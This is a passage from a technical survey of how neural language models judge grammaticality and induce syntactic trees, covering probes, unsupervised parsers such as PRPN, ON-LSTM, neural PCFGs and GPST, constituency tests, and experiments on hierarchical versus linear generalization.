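| BLiMP sentences judged singly, AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA sentences, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym sentences, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

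The probe's advantage over probability is largest on single sentences, where a cut-off on probability works worst. The probe is unlikely to have learned the specific rules tested in BLiMP and CoLA from its own training, because it never saw their labels and its training errors were much cruder than the errors in those tests. It did worse than probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which suggests that it responds mainly to form. It also did worse on English ellipsis, where a speaker omits repeated words, and on Dutch pairs, where it was right 77% of the time and probability 84%.

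Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe. They averaged the vectors of acceptable sentences and the vectors of unacceptable ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the vector space, and the probe classifies a sentence by whether its vector points along or against it. They computed the direction from 1,600 examples published by linguists and tested it on BLiMP in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights. They counted the probe as successful on a BLiMP set if it beat a probe fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five points. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model and 94.0% in the largest.

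The successful probes had modest accuracy on single sentences, classifying about two-thirds of the English sentences correctly in five of the models with the strongest results, compared with half for guessing. Li and Kim also used the probe to choose between the sentences of a pair. Compared with choosing by probability, the probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in larger ones.

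They also checked whether the direction was just measuring probability. They recomputed it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would choose wrongly. Average accuracy fell by 3.2 points at most. Making the test sentences implausible lowered accuracy by about one point on average. The probe did not distinguish good sentences from bad ones at the word just before the one that makes a sentence ungrammatical, but it did from that word on, which is also consistent with a response to errors.

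The probe used linguists' labels, but a single direction cannot store a separate rule for each construction, and the probe worked on constructions that were not in the sentences used to fit it. It is therefore better evidence than a trained CoLA classifier that the model already distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. We still don't know what produces this distinction. Li and Kim have not linked it to the model's representation of sentence structure, and they leave open whether a sentence on the ungrammatical side also lacks a parse.

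## Giving the same models both tests

RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel build trees but cannot reject a sentence, and a CoLA classifier builds no trees. A language model that produces its own trees can take both tests, because researchers can compare its trees with a treebank's and read acceptability judgements from its probabilities. Such models spread after 2017, when researchers began training latent tree models to predict or reconstruct text instead of training them on a labelled task. Predicting text may reward good trees more than natural language inference does, because a later word can depend on the structure before it, as the verb does after "the keys to the cabinet".

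### Trees from predicting the next word

*Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) described an early model of this kind, the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN). A small parsing network in PRPN estimates how closely neighbouring words belong together, and these estimates control which earlier words the model uses to predict the next one. The estimates are soft weights, so the gradient of the prediction error can pass back into the parsing network.

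Phu Mon Htut, Kyunghyun Cho and Samuel Bowman had two reasons to doubt PRPN when they replicated it in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (2018). Its parser decides where to split without seeing any words to the right, and Linzen and colleagues had shown that sequential language models are weak on agreement. PRPN still beat the earlier latent tree models by large margins on both the *Wall Street Journal* and MultiNLI. With punctuation removed, however, its mean F1 on the Penn Treebank was 37.4, below the 39.5 for right-branching trees.

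Yikang Shen and colleagues followed PRPN with the ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM), which ranks the numbers in its memory cell. To erase a high-ranking number, the network must also erase every number ranked below it. The idea is that the end of a large constituent makes more of the memory obsolete than the end of a small one, so how much the network erases at each word should show where the large constituents begin and end. ON-LSTM's trees had a mean F1 of 47.7.

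### A parser that favours right-branching trees

PRPN and ON-LSTM produce one score per word, and a separate procedure turns the scores into a tree. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) examined this procedure in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*. The procedure finds the word with the highest score, splits the sentence just before it, and repeats this within each part. If "sat" has the highest score in "the cat sat down", the first split gives "the cat" and "sat down".

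Because "sat" is also the highest-scoring word in the new right-hand part, the next split always separates it from whatever follows. The procedure can therefore never produce the tree ((the cat) ((sat down) quietly)). It can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees for five words. By Dyer and colleagues' count, it can produce 2,327 of the 4,862 trees for ten words, and the share keeps falling as sentences get longer.

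The trees the procedure can produce tend to branch to the right. With random scores, the last three words of a long sentence are twice as likely to form a constituent as the first three. English also tends to branch to the right, so random scores give an F1 of 19.9, compared with 18.3 for trees drawn uniformly from all possible trees. In the mirror-image version of the procedure, which splits just after the highest-scoring word, random scores give 16.8.

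Dyer and colleagues then applied the procedure to an ordinary LSTM language model of the same size as ON-LSTM, scoring each word by the total of the LSTM's forget gates at that word. The trees had an F1 of 47.0, almost the same as ON-LSTM's 47.7, although ON-LSTM did better on sentences of up to ten words (65.1 against 60.1). With the mirror-image procedure, the same LSTM's F1 was only 33.8. So the special architecture added little on sentences of ordinary length, and much of the F1 depended on using the version of the procedure that suits English. This bias cannot explain the whole result, since random scores give less than half the F1 that the forget gates give. But 47 is only about eight points above the F1 of strictly right-branching trees, which need no network.

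### Trees from grammars and reconstruction

Two other methods fill in a chart, like the model of Maillard and colleagues, so they can produce any binary tree. For every span, the Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoder (DIORA) computes an inside vector, which summarises the words in the span, and an outside vector, which summarises the rest of the sentence. For "cat" in "the cat sat down", the outside vector contains information only from "the" and "sat down", and the network has to identify "cat" from it. Training adjusts the weights of the splits to improve these reconstructions, and the tree consists of the splits with the largest weights.

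A neural PCFG learns an explicit grammar instead. PCFG stands for probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules such as A → B C, each with a probability. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a sentence *x* is the sum over all its trees:

$$p(x) = \sum_t p(t, x)$$

A program can compute this sum exactly with a chart. The symbols A, B and C start without meaning, and a neural network calculates the rule probabilities from a vector for each symbol. Training raises the probability of the sentences in the corpus. The first neural PCFG, which Kim, Dyer and Rush published in 2019, had a mean F1 of 50.8. Their compound version, which adjusts the rules to each sentence, reached 55.2.

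### Unsupervised parsing in 2026

Later researchers mostly gave these grammars more symbols, up to several thousand. Park and Kim (2025) argue in *Probability Distribution Collapse* that much of this growth was wasteful, because many symbols ended up with nearly identical rules. They redesigned the network that computes the probabilities, and a grammar with 90 phrase symbols then reached an F1 of 70.2. They also steered the grammar towards trees from other unsupervised parsers, as in their earlier paper, *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024). Different kinds of parser have different biases, so combining their trees cancels some of the biases that Dyer and colleagues warned about. When Park and Kim steered a 30-symbol grammar with the treebank's own trees instead, it still reached only 73.7.

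Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) simplified the network further in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*. Their Hol-PCFG scored 64.6 when they trained it to maximize the probability of the corpus. Late in training, sentence probability is only weakly related to F1, so that objective is a poor guide to good trees. A newer objective, SemInfo, uses paraphrases written by a large language model and rewards trees whose constituents recur across the paraphrases. Hol-PCFG reached 68.1 with SemInfo, though the paraphrases bring in knowledge from a model that was trained on far more text.

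| Parser | Mean F1 on the Penn Treebank |
|---|---|
| PRPN | 37.4 |
| Right-branching trees | 39.5 |
| ON-LSTM | 47.7 |
| Neural PCFG | 50.8 |
| S-DIORA (a DIORA variant that encodes a single tree) | 57.6 |
| Hol-PCFG | 64.6 |
| Hol-PCFG with paraphrases | 68.1 |
| Park and Kim, with trees from other parsers | 70.2 |
| Best possible binary trees | 84.3 |

These scores exclude punctuation. According to *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), a conventional parser trained on treebank trees reaches an F1 of 95 on a stricter measure that also requires correct labels.

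Results in other languages are better evidence that the newer grammars do more than favor right-branching trees. Japanese branches mostly to the left, so left-branching trees score 29.4 and right-branching ones 9.8. Hol-PCFG scored 59.5 on Japanese with the same settings as for English. Its average over ten languages other than English was 46.4, compared with 21.3 for right-branching trees.

### GPST, a transformer that builds its own trees

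A grammar with a few thousand symbols predicts text much worse than a transformer, so it is a poor candidate for acceptability tests. Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024) combined tree building with a transformer language model in *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (GPST). GPST generates a sentence and its tree together, using two moves that work like SPINN's SHIFT and REDUCE. GEN predicts the next word and puts it on a stack, and COMP merges the top two items on the stack. For "the cat sat down", the correct tree corresponds to GEN *the*, GEN *cat*, COMP, GEN *sat*, GEN *down*, COMP, COMP.

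At each step, the lower layers of the transformer assign probabilities to GEN and COMP. If the move is GEN, the remaining layers assign a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The probability of the sentence together with its tree is the product of the probabilities of the chosen moves and words. To get the probability of the sentence alone, the program sums this product over the most probable trees it finds.

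During training nobody supplies the moves, so a second network, the composition model, has to find a tree first. It is a faster version of DIORA that skips most of the chart. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The composition model computes inside and outside vectors for a sentence and scores the ways of splitting each span. Starting from the whole sentence, the program follows the best split each time, which gives one tree.
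2. The program converts the tree into GEN and COMP moves. It then updates the weights of both networks, so that the transformer predicts the moves and words better and the composition model reconstructs each word better from its outside vector.

The transformer needs a vector for "the cat" as soon as it has merged the two words. Computing these vectors in order would be slow, so during training the program reuses the inside vectors from the first step, which are already available for every constituent. These vectors blend several splits, whereas the finished model merges exactly two items at a time. Hu, Ji and colleagues think this mismatch may explain why GPST's advantage is smaller when it generates text.

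When the error in predicting the next word could influence the scores of the splits, the trees leaned to the left, probably because a left-branching tree merges everything so far into one item and so gives each prediction more context. Hu, Ji and colleagues therefore blocked that part of the gradient, so that only the reconstruction error shaped the choice of tree. This raised one model's F1 from 42.5 to 57.5. Earlier tree-building models that learned only from predicting the next word may have been pushed to the left in the same way.

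### GPST's trees and judgements

Hu, Ji and colleagues trained GPST on WikiText-103 (116 million tokens) and OpenWebText (9 billion), with GPT-2 models trained on the same text for comparison. Before scoring GPST's trees, they trained it further on the treebank's sentences, but not on the treebank's own trees. For CoLA, they trained every model on the labels. They also ran 34 suites of syntactic tests, which need no labels because a model passes by assigning certain words higher or lower probability than the alternatives, as the grammar requires.

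| Model | Training text | Tree F1 | CoLA (MCC) | Syntactic suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPST, small | WikiText-103 | 57.5 | 0.284 | 73.4 |
| GPT-2, small | WikiText-103 | – | 0.278 | 66.6 |
| GPST, small | OpenWebText | 54.0 | 0.445 | 82.6 |
| GPT-2, small | OpenWebText | – | 0.405 | 83.3 |
| GPST, medium | OpenWebText | 56.3 | 0.508 | 87.2 |
| GPT-2, medium | OpenWebText | – | 0.476 | 83.0 |

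GPST did better than GPT-2 in most of these comparisons, but not all of the margins are reliable. A small GPT-2 with one more layer scored 0.441 on CoLA, nearly as high as GPST. Hu, Ji and colleagues also warn that the syntactic suites are small and the results noisy, since the medium GPT-2 did slightly worse than the small one.

Between the first and last GPST rows, the CoLA score rose by more than three quarters and the syntactic score by 14 points, while the F1 of the trees fell slightly. More text and a larger network made GPST much better at judging sentences but brought its trees no closer to the treebank's. Hu, Ji and colleagues suspect that web addresses and other non-linguistic material in OpenWebText made the trees worse.

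### Three architectures on equal terms

Arps and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two tests. They call a network a structure-inducing language model if it learns by predicting text and produces parse structures without being shown any. They trained three such models and a plain transformer on about 100 million tokens of English from BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble the language a child encounters. Each English model had about 15 million weights. They trained each tree-building model three times with different random seeds.

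One of the three was GPST. The other two, StructFormer and the Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network (UDGN), learn by filling in hidden words and produce dependency links instead of constituents. In StructFormer, a small parser inside a transformer estimates which word is the head of which, and these estimates limit which words can attend to each other. UDGN uses the same idea but estimates the links after an LSTM reads the sentence in both directions.

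The table gives accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs for the best run of each tree-building model.

| Test | Plain transformer | StructFormer | GPST | UDGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 76.3 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 85.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 | 73.8 |
| Agreement with a distracting relative clause | 67.0 | 66.3 | 73.7 | 59.4 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 93.8 | 91.2 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
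| Ellipsis | 80.7 | 75.8 | 59.2 | 75.8 |

The plain transformer, which builds no tree, did best overall and beat GPST in seven of the twelve categories. GPST led on subject-verb agreement, especially when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb, which is where a tree should help most. But it did far worse than the transformer on ellipsis and on determiner-noun agreement ("this cat" versus "this cats"), where the two words are usually close together. One run per model is weak evidence for differences of a few points.

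GPST's trees scored an F1 of about 42 against the output of a conventional parser. Hu, Ji and colleagues had reported 54 to 57, but their models were larger and had also trained on the treebank's sentences. Without a score for right-branching trees on the BabyLM text, it is hard to tell how much grammar the 42 reflects. The dependency links were worse. StructFormer chose the same head as the parser for only 14% to 26% of words, depending on the run, and most of UDGN's links also differed from the parser's.

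All three architectures produced different structures when Arps and colleagues retrained them with different random seeds. One GPST run had an F1 of 16 with left-branching trees and another had 40, so even the direction of branching depended on the seed. Within a run, the structures changed little after the first 50,000 training steps.

### Brackets instead of words

Arps and colleagues also trained the models on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets and, like ListOps, have a known structure. The string "( [ ] )" belongs to the Dyck language with two types of bracket, while "( [ ) ]" does not, because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it. Three of the languages they used had one, two and 64 types of bracket. In a fourth, some brackets had no fixed type and could pair with either of two others, much as "fish" can go with "swims" or "swim".

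They then made minimal pairs by swapping brackets or replacing one with another type. On strings of the lengths used in training, every model was nearly 100% accurate. On strings up to twice as long, GPST was the most accurate in every setting, and its accuracy fell least as the distance between the two brackets grew. UDGN beat the plain transformer by 8.8 points on one kind of swap, and StructFormer was only slightly better than the transformer.

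GPST also found the right structure for many of these strings. Its trees contained 88% of the correct constituents in the language with 64 bracket types, and about half in the language with only one type, where the brackets give fewer clues.

Arps and colleagues claim in their introduction that GPST "outperforms both transformers and other SiLMs" (structure-inducing language models) on minimal pairs. That is true of the bracket languages but not of BLiMP as a whole, where the transformer beat all three models, as their own summary acknowledges. The difference is not surprising, because GPST's stack is well suited to matching brackets over long distances, while most BLiMP pairs are short and many depend on facts about particular words.

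### Supplied trees and self-learned trees

Good trees can clearly help a language model. In *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) parsed a corpus of news text with a conventional parser and trained transformers to generate the sentences and their trees together. They compared a GPT-2 trained on the words alone with 16 designs that merge the parts of a constituent into one vector, testing all of them on the kind of syntactic suites that Hu, Ji and colleagues used.

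The plain GPT-2 scored 64.1, and 12 of the 16 designs scored between 73 and 82. The other four, which scored between 41 and 52, used a small separate network to merge any number of parts at once. Zhao and colleagues think this network was too weak for the job. The design closest to GPST, which merges two parts at a time, scored 80.1.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether any brackets would help, simply by giving the transformer more steps of computation. They used a GPT-2 that wrote brackets but had no merging function. It scored 78.1 with the parser's binary trees, 54.2 with left-branching trees and 42.5 with right-branching trees. The last two scores were lower than with no trees at all. In 2018, by contrast, Shi, Zhou and colleagues found that trivial trees did as well as a parser's on most tasks. Their networks only had to encode a sentence for some other purpose, whereas the GPT-2 also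 had to predict the brackets and was tested on syntax.

One reason GPST lost to a plain transformer on BLiMP is that its self-learned trees come from the same text the plain transformer reads, so they can only help the network organise what is already there. A parser's trees add information that raw text lacks, because the parser learned from thousands of sentences that linguists had analysed by hand, and its trees pass on part of that knowledge. The gap in quality between the two kinds of tree is large. The recurrent networks in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, which were trained on BabyLM text with a parser's trees, produced trees with labelled F1 scores of 89 to 92 on the Penn Treebank.

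Poor trees can also do harm, as the left-branching and right-branching ones did. An F1 of 42 means many of GPST's merges are wrong, and predicting each COMP move uses some of its capacity. But self-learned trees don't always hurt, since GPST beat GPT-2 on the syntactic suites in two of the three comparisons by Hu, Ji and colleagues. Their models were larger, their tests were different, and nobody in these studies trained one design on one corpus with both kinds of tree, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the source of the trees.

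### Building trees out of acceptability judgements

Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020) connected the two tests directly in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*. They automated constituency tests like those Williams and colleagues applied to "shot his gun". A program replaces a span with "it", "ones" or "did so", moves it to the front or the end, joins it to a copy of itself with "and", or puts it into a frame such as "it was ... that". A network then estimates the probability that each new sentence is grammatical, and the span's score is the average of these probabilities.

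Three of the tests show how this works for "the cat sat down". The table assumes a perfect judge that gives 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.

| Span | Replace with "it" | Replace with "did so" | Join to a copy with "and" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | It sat down (1) | Did so sat down (0) | The cat and the cat sat down (1) | 2/3 |
| sat down | The cat it (0) | The cat did so (1) | The cat sat down and sat down (1) | 2/3 |
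| cat sat | The it down (0) | The did so down (0) | The cat sat and cat sat down (0) | 0 |
| the cat sat | It down (0) | Did so down (0) | The cat sat and the cat sat down (1) | 1/3 |
| cat sat down | The it (0) | The did so (0) | The cat sat down and cat sat down (0) | 0 |

The score of a tree is the sum of the scores of its spans. The tree ((the cat) (sat down)) gets 4/3, the left-branching tree gets 1 and the right-branching tree gets 2/3. The program therefore correctly chooses the first, even though "the cat sat" wrongly passes the third test because it is a sentence in its own right. Such errors are common. In the experiments, joining with "and" initially passed almost half of the spans that were not constituents. No single test had an F1 above 21 when the program judged each span separately, but the full parser scored 48.2, partly because its spans have to form one tree.

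Cao and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, as the judge by teaching it to distinguish 5 million news sentences from damaged copies, much as Warstadt and colleagues had done for CoLA. They then refined it by parsing a batch of sentences, assuming that the trees were right, and training the judge to accept the altered sentences for spans in the trees and reject those for other spans. This raised the mean F1 over four runs to 62.8, 23 points above right-branching trees. When they refined a parser that scored spans directly, without constituency tests, its F1 was only about 12. The knowledge that linguists had put into the tests was therefore essential, and the parser is unsupervised only in the sense that it was not trained on annotated trees.

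The parser's remaining mistakes often come from the tests. In "they want to work a lot", it groups "to work" because "they want it a lot" is acceptable. *Focused Contrastive Training for Test-based Constituency Analysis (2021)* reports that, for tests based on replacement words, using a span's best result works better than averaging the results or taking a vote. One clear success may be better evidence than several failures, since even a true constituent such as a noun phrase should fail the "did so" test.

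### How far the tests agree

The model that scored higher on CoLA produced worse parse trees. RoBERTa trained on CoLA's labels had an MCC of 0.73 on the development set, while the version trained on damaged sentences had 0.21. But the second version's trees were about six F1 points better when the models were used for constituency tests, before refinement. Cao and colleagues suggest that the results of a failed constituency test, such as "the it down", look more like randomly damaged text than like the examples in linguistics papers.

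Refinement made the judge better at parsing but probably worse at judging English. It accepted "did so" in place of a prepositional phrase 17% of the time before refinement and 73% afterwards, as in "the cat sat did so" for "the cat sat on the mat". The refined network had learned to use acceptance to mark constituents.

A high score on one test is a poor predictor of a high score on the other. GPST's judgements improved greatly with more text, but its trees did not, and the plain transformer had the best judgements in the comparison by Arps and colleagues without building any trees. Yamaki and colleagues also found that Hol-PCFG and an earlier neural PCFG gave similar probabilities to unseen sentences but parsed them differently. Most of the evidence that the two abilities are connected comes from experiments in which researchers built in the connection, either by supplying a parser's trees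 or by using linguists' constituency tests.

Constituency tests also cannot show which tree a network assigns to "I saw the man with the telescope". A good judge should accept both "I saw him" and "I did so with the telescope", and these replacements support different trees.

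## Whether a high score shows hierarchical structure

A network's correct judgements show that it has learned hierarchical rules only if three conditions hold. The judgements must depend on word order. They must not be reproducible by a simple rule about word order. And the network must follow the hierarchical rule on kinds of sentence that were missing from its training, where a linear rule would give a different answer.

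### Shuffled sentences

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers need word order. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six yes-or-no tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including CoLA. For each task they kept only examples the classifier had got right, with equal numbers of each label, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the three classifiers and ten shuffles. A classifier that ignores word order would score 100, and one that gives every shuffled sentence the same answer would score 50.

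| Task | Question for the classifier | Words shuffled | Groups of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable? | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE | Does a text entail the sentence? | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
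| QNLI | Does a text answer the question? | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

On CoLA, 50.7% of the answers stayed the same after shuffling. This is the right behaviour, because half of the sentences were unacceptable to begin with and the classifiers rejected nearly every shuffled sentence. Pham and colleagues define a sensitivity score, (100 − p)/50, where p is the percentage of unchanged answers. CoLA scores 0.99 and the other tasks between 0.21 and 0.49.

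On the other tasks, a few words are often enough to determine the answer. A classifier labelled "the film's performances are thrilling" positive in any word order, presumably because of "thrilling". On the two inference tasks, RTE and QNLI, 76% and 89% of answers stayed the same when the words were shuffled. This fits the earlier finding that trivial trees work about as well as a parser's on natural language inference. Good trees can add little to the score on a task that hardly needs word order.

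The last column is harder to interpret for CoLA. Swapping two nouns usually doesn't change a sentence's structure, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", so a classifier that detects grammaticality should mostly give the same label. The CoLA classifiers changed 28% of their labels. Some changes are correct, since swapping nouns can break agreement, as it would in "the keys to the cabinet are", but others may be due to odd meanings.

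A model that is sensitive to word order but has no representation of hierarchy can pass the shuffling test perfectly and still get agreement wrong. A bigram model, for example, stores only the probability of each word given the one before it. It gives "table the on are cabinet the to keys the" a tiny probability because pairs such as "the on" almost never occur. But it also gives "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" a higher probability than the correct sentence if "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". Shuffling groups of three words doesn't help much, since a bigram model can detect the unlikely word pairs where the groups meet.

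### What simple rules can do

Minimal pairs are a stricter test than shuffling, but many of them also have a linear solution. Take the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun before it:

- The key to the cabinet is missing. The nearest noun is "cabinet", so the rule gives "is", which is right.
- The key to the cabinets is missing. The nearest noun is "cabinets", so the rule gives "are", which is wrong.

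Only the sentence about the cabinets distinguishes the nearest-noun rule from the hierarchical one, and the rule "agree with the first noun" gets both sentences right. BLiMP has six sets of pairs on subject-verb agreement. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) points out that four of them put the verb next to its subject. The other two put a noun in between, but the head of the subject is always the first noun in the sentence.

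They then measured how well models without any grammar score on BLiMP and on Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary. They compared BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about 5 million tokens of speech to children, with 5-gram models trained on the same speech. The 5-gram models predict each word, or each part of speech, from the four before it. They also wrote simple rules by hand and applied one to each set of sentence pairs, sometimes using the same rule for several sets.

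| Model | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.9 | 60.7 |
| 5-gram model of words | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| 5-gram model of parts of speech | 57.6 | 37.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 94.0 | 84.4 |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and on 23 of BLiMP's 67. Some of the hand-written rules have nothing to do with grammar. The rule "choose the sentence whose third-last word is 'the'" completely solves a Zorro set about islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of. The rule "choose the sentence without 'ever'" works on several BLiMP sets.

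The hand-written rules are the weaker part of this argument. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote them while able to see the answers, and they say that networks may not use such rules. A language model never trains on the benchmark's labels, so a quirk of one template can only help it if the same quirk holds in ordinary text, as the nearest-noun rule usually does. The 5-gram scores and BabyBERTa's errors are therefore better evidence. On the four sets where the verb directly follows its subject, BabyBERTa was right 60% to 69% of the time. On the two sets with another noun between subject and verb, it was right 29.0% and 35.6% of the time, well below chance, as expected of a model that relies on nearby nouns. The plain transformer of Arps and colleagues, trained on about twenty times as much text, got 67.0% on BLiMP's pairs with a relative clause between subject and verb.

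Harder sentences rule out more shortcuts. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are for his car", the verb "holds" agrees with "man", which is neither the first noun nor the nearest. Lappin reviews two experiments on such sentences. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that seven transformers, versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, were nearly perfect when the inner subject stood next to its verb. When a three-word phrase separated them, the models fell below chance, while people generally do better. Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that people in such experiments get instructions, while the models had got none. He gave two versions of another model, Chinchilla, two example sentences before testing them. The smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on nearly all of the nested sentences. Chinchilla is also much bigger than GPT-2, so the examples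 may not explain all of the improvement, but a low score without them is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

### Training data that fit two rules

Even a hard test can't show why a network follows the hierarchical rule. Its training data may have included thousands of sentences that contradict the linear rule. To find out which rule a network learns without such evidence, researchers train it on examples that fit both rules and test it on examples where the rules disagree.

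The classic case is the English yes-or-no question, which speakers form by moving an auxiliary (a verb such as "is", "has" or "does") to the front of the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The man is happy. | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
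| The man is greeting the boy who is tall. | Is the man greeting the boy who is tall? | Is the man greeting the boy who is tall? |
| The man who is tall is happy. | Is the man who is tall happy? | Is the man who tall is happy? |

All the training questions are of the kinds in the top two rows. The test uses statements like the one in the bottom row, in which a relative clause modifies the subject.

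McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran this experiment with an artificial vocabulary of 75 words. Their networks read a statement and a marker, then wrote out either the same statement or the question. Each test sentence had two different auxiliaries, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", so the question would begin with "do" if the network followed the hierarchical rule and "don't" if it followed the linear one. In a second task, the networks put sentences into the present tense. Given "My zebra by the yaks swam", a network would write "swims" if it made the verb agree with the subject and "swim" if it made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

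The table gives the median percentage, over 100 runs, of test sentences that followed the hierarchical rule. A GRU is similar to an LSTM but simpler.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 4 |
| GRU | 1 | 4 |
| GRU with one type of attention | 78 | 0 |
| ON-LSTM | 5 | 5 |
| GRU, with the correct brackets written into the text | 35 | 0 |
| Tree network with right-branching trees | 5 | 7 |
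| Tree network with the correct trees | 99 | 94 |

One task is not enough to show that a network has learned hierarchical structure. The GRU with attention looked hierarchical on questions but followed the nearest-noun rule every time on tense. The ON-LSTM, a latent tree model, did no better than an ordinary LSTM. Only a network that merged words in the order of the correct parse trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a hierarchical preference may have to come from syntactic structure built into the network, at least when it learns from text alone.

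### Transformers that change rules late in training

Early results for transformers were similar. Jackson Petty and Robert Frank reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that transformers did best on ordinary test sentences but still strongly favoured the linear rule. They suggested that transformers succeed on syntactic benchmarks mainly because their training sets are large.

That conclusion depended on when the researchers stopped training. Researchers usually stop once accuracy on sentences like the training ones no longer improves. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained far beyond that point. At the usual stopping point, their transformers on average followed the hierarchical rule on fewer than 40% of the test questions and fewer than 50% of the tense sentences. By the end of training, these averages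 had risen to nearly 90% and nearly 80%. Most transformers of intermediate depth made this change, but those with very few or very many layers rarely did.

For each sentence, Murty and colleagues also found the binary tree that came closest to describing the transformer's computation. These trees moved towards the correct parses in all the networks, including those that went on applying the linear rule, and they sometimes matched the parses better than right-branching trees did. The best-fitting trees described the computation of the successful networks more closely than that of the others. So a network's best-fitting trees can look grammatical while its answers still follow word order, which is a further reason not to judge a network by its trees alone.

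Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced the difference between the earlier results to the training objective. They trained transformers on five tasks of this type, with up to five objectives for each. Language models are trained to predict every word of the statement and the question, while the other objectives count errors only in the output, such as the question or its first auxiliary. Only language modelling gave good results on all five tasks. Its average score on English questions was about 75%, and some runs reached 100%. GRUs trained as language models also learned the hierarchical rule for questions, so the failure of sequential networks in McCoy and colleagues' experiments was partly due to the objective.

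Their explanation is that the hierarchical rule is simpler when the network has to account for whole sentences. They compared two kinds of grammar for the same data: a phrase-structure grammar, which follows the hierarchical rule, and a regular grammar, which builds sentences from left to right and follows the linear one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar G given the data D is

$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(D \mid G)\,P(G)$$

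where P(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits and P(G) is higher for simpler grammars. The hierarchical grammar usually came out ahead. On one dataset the regular grammar did, and there the transformers failed to learn the hierarchical rule. This is a correlation over a handful of small artificial datasets, so it supports the explanation without proving it.

### What makes the data ambiguous

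The training questions in these experiments fit both rules, but the rest of the training data is less neutral between them. In half of the examples, the network has to copy a statement, and some of those statements have a relative clause inside the subject, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Linguists call this centre embedding because one clause interrupts another.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied only these copying examples and trained 50 transformers on each version. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most did. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was 100% in every case. The networks therefore got their preference from indirect evidence in the data. Qin and colleagues suggest that this evidence matters because a centre-embedded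 clause can be any length, so short stretches of text no longer predict which verb belongs to which subject.

The runs also differed widely on mixed data. Some ended at 100% on the hierarchical test, some ended at 0%, and others swung back and forth throughout training. Every run that settled had committed to one rule. A single run of such an experiment is weak evidence, for the same reason that a single set of induced trees is.

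### The same design with acceptability judgements

Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, turned the design into an acceptability test for BERT, which had already been trained on about 3.3 billion words of ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on sentences whose main-clause auxiliary was also the last auxiliary, so "the last auxiliary moves to the front" and "the main auxiliary moves to the front" gave the same labels. In the test sentences, the main auxiliary came before the other one, so the two rules gave different labels.

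| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Has the man who is going seen the cat? | Is the man who going has seen the cat? |
| Test | Has the man seen the cat who is going? | Is the man has seen the cat who going? |

A classifier that had learned the linear rule would label both sentences in a test pair wrongly. All 20 classifiers labelled more than 99% of the test pairs correctly. Random guessing would get 25%, because a pair counts as correct only if both sentences are labelled correctly.

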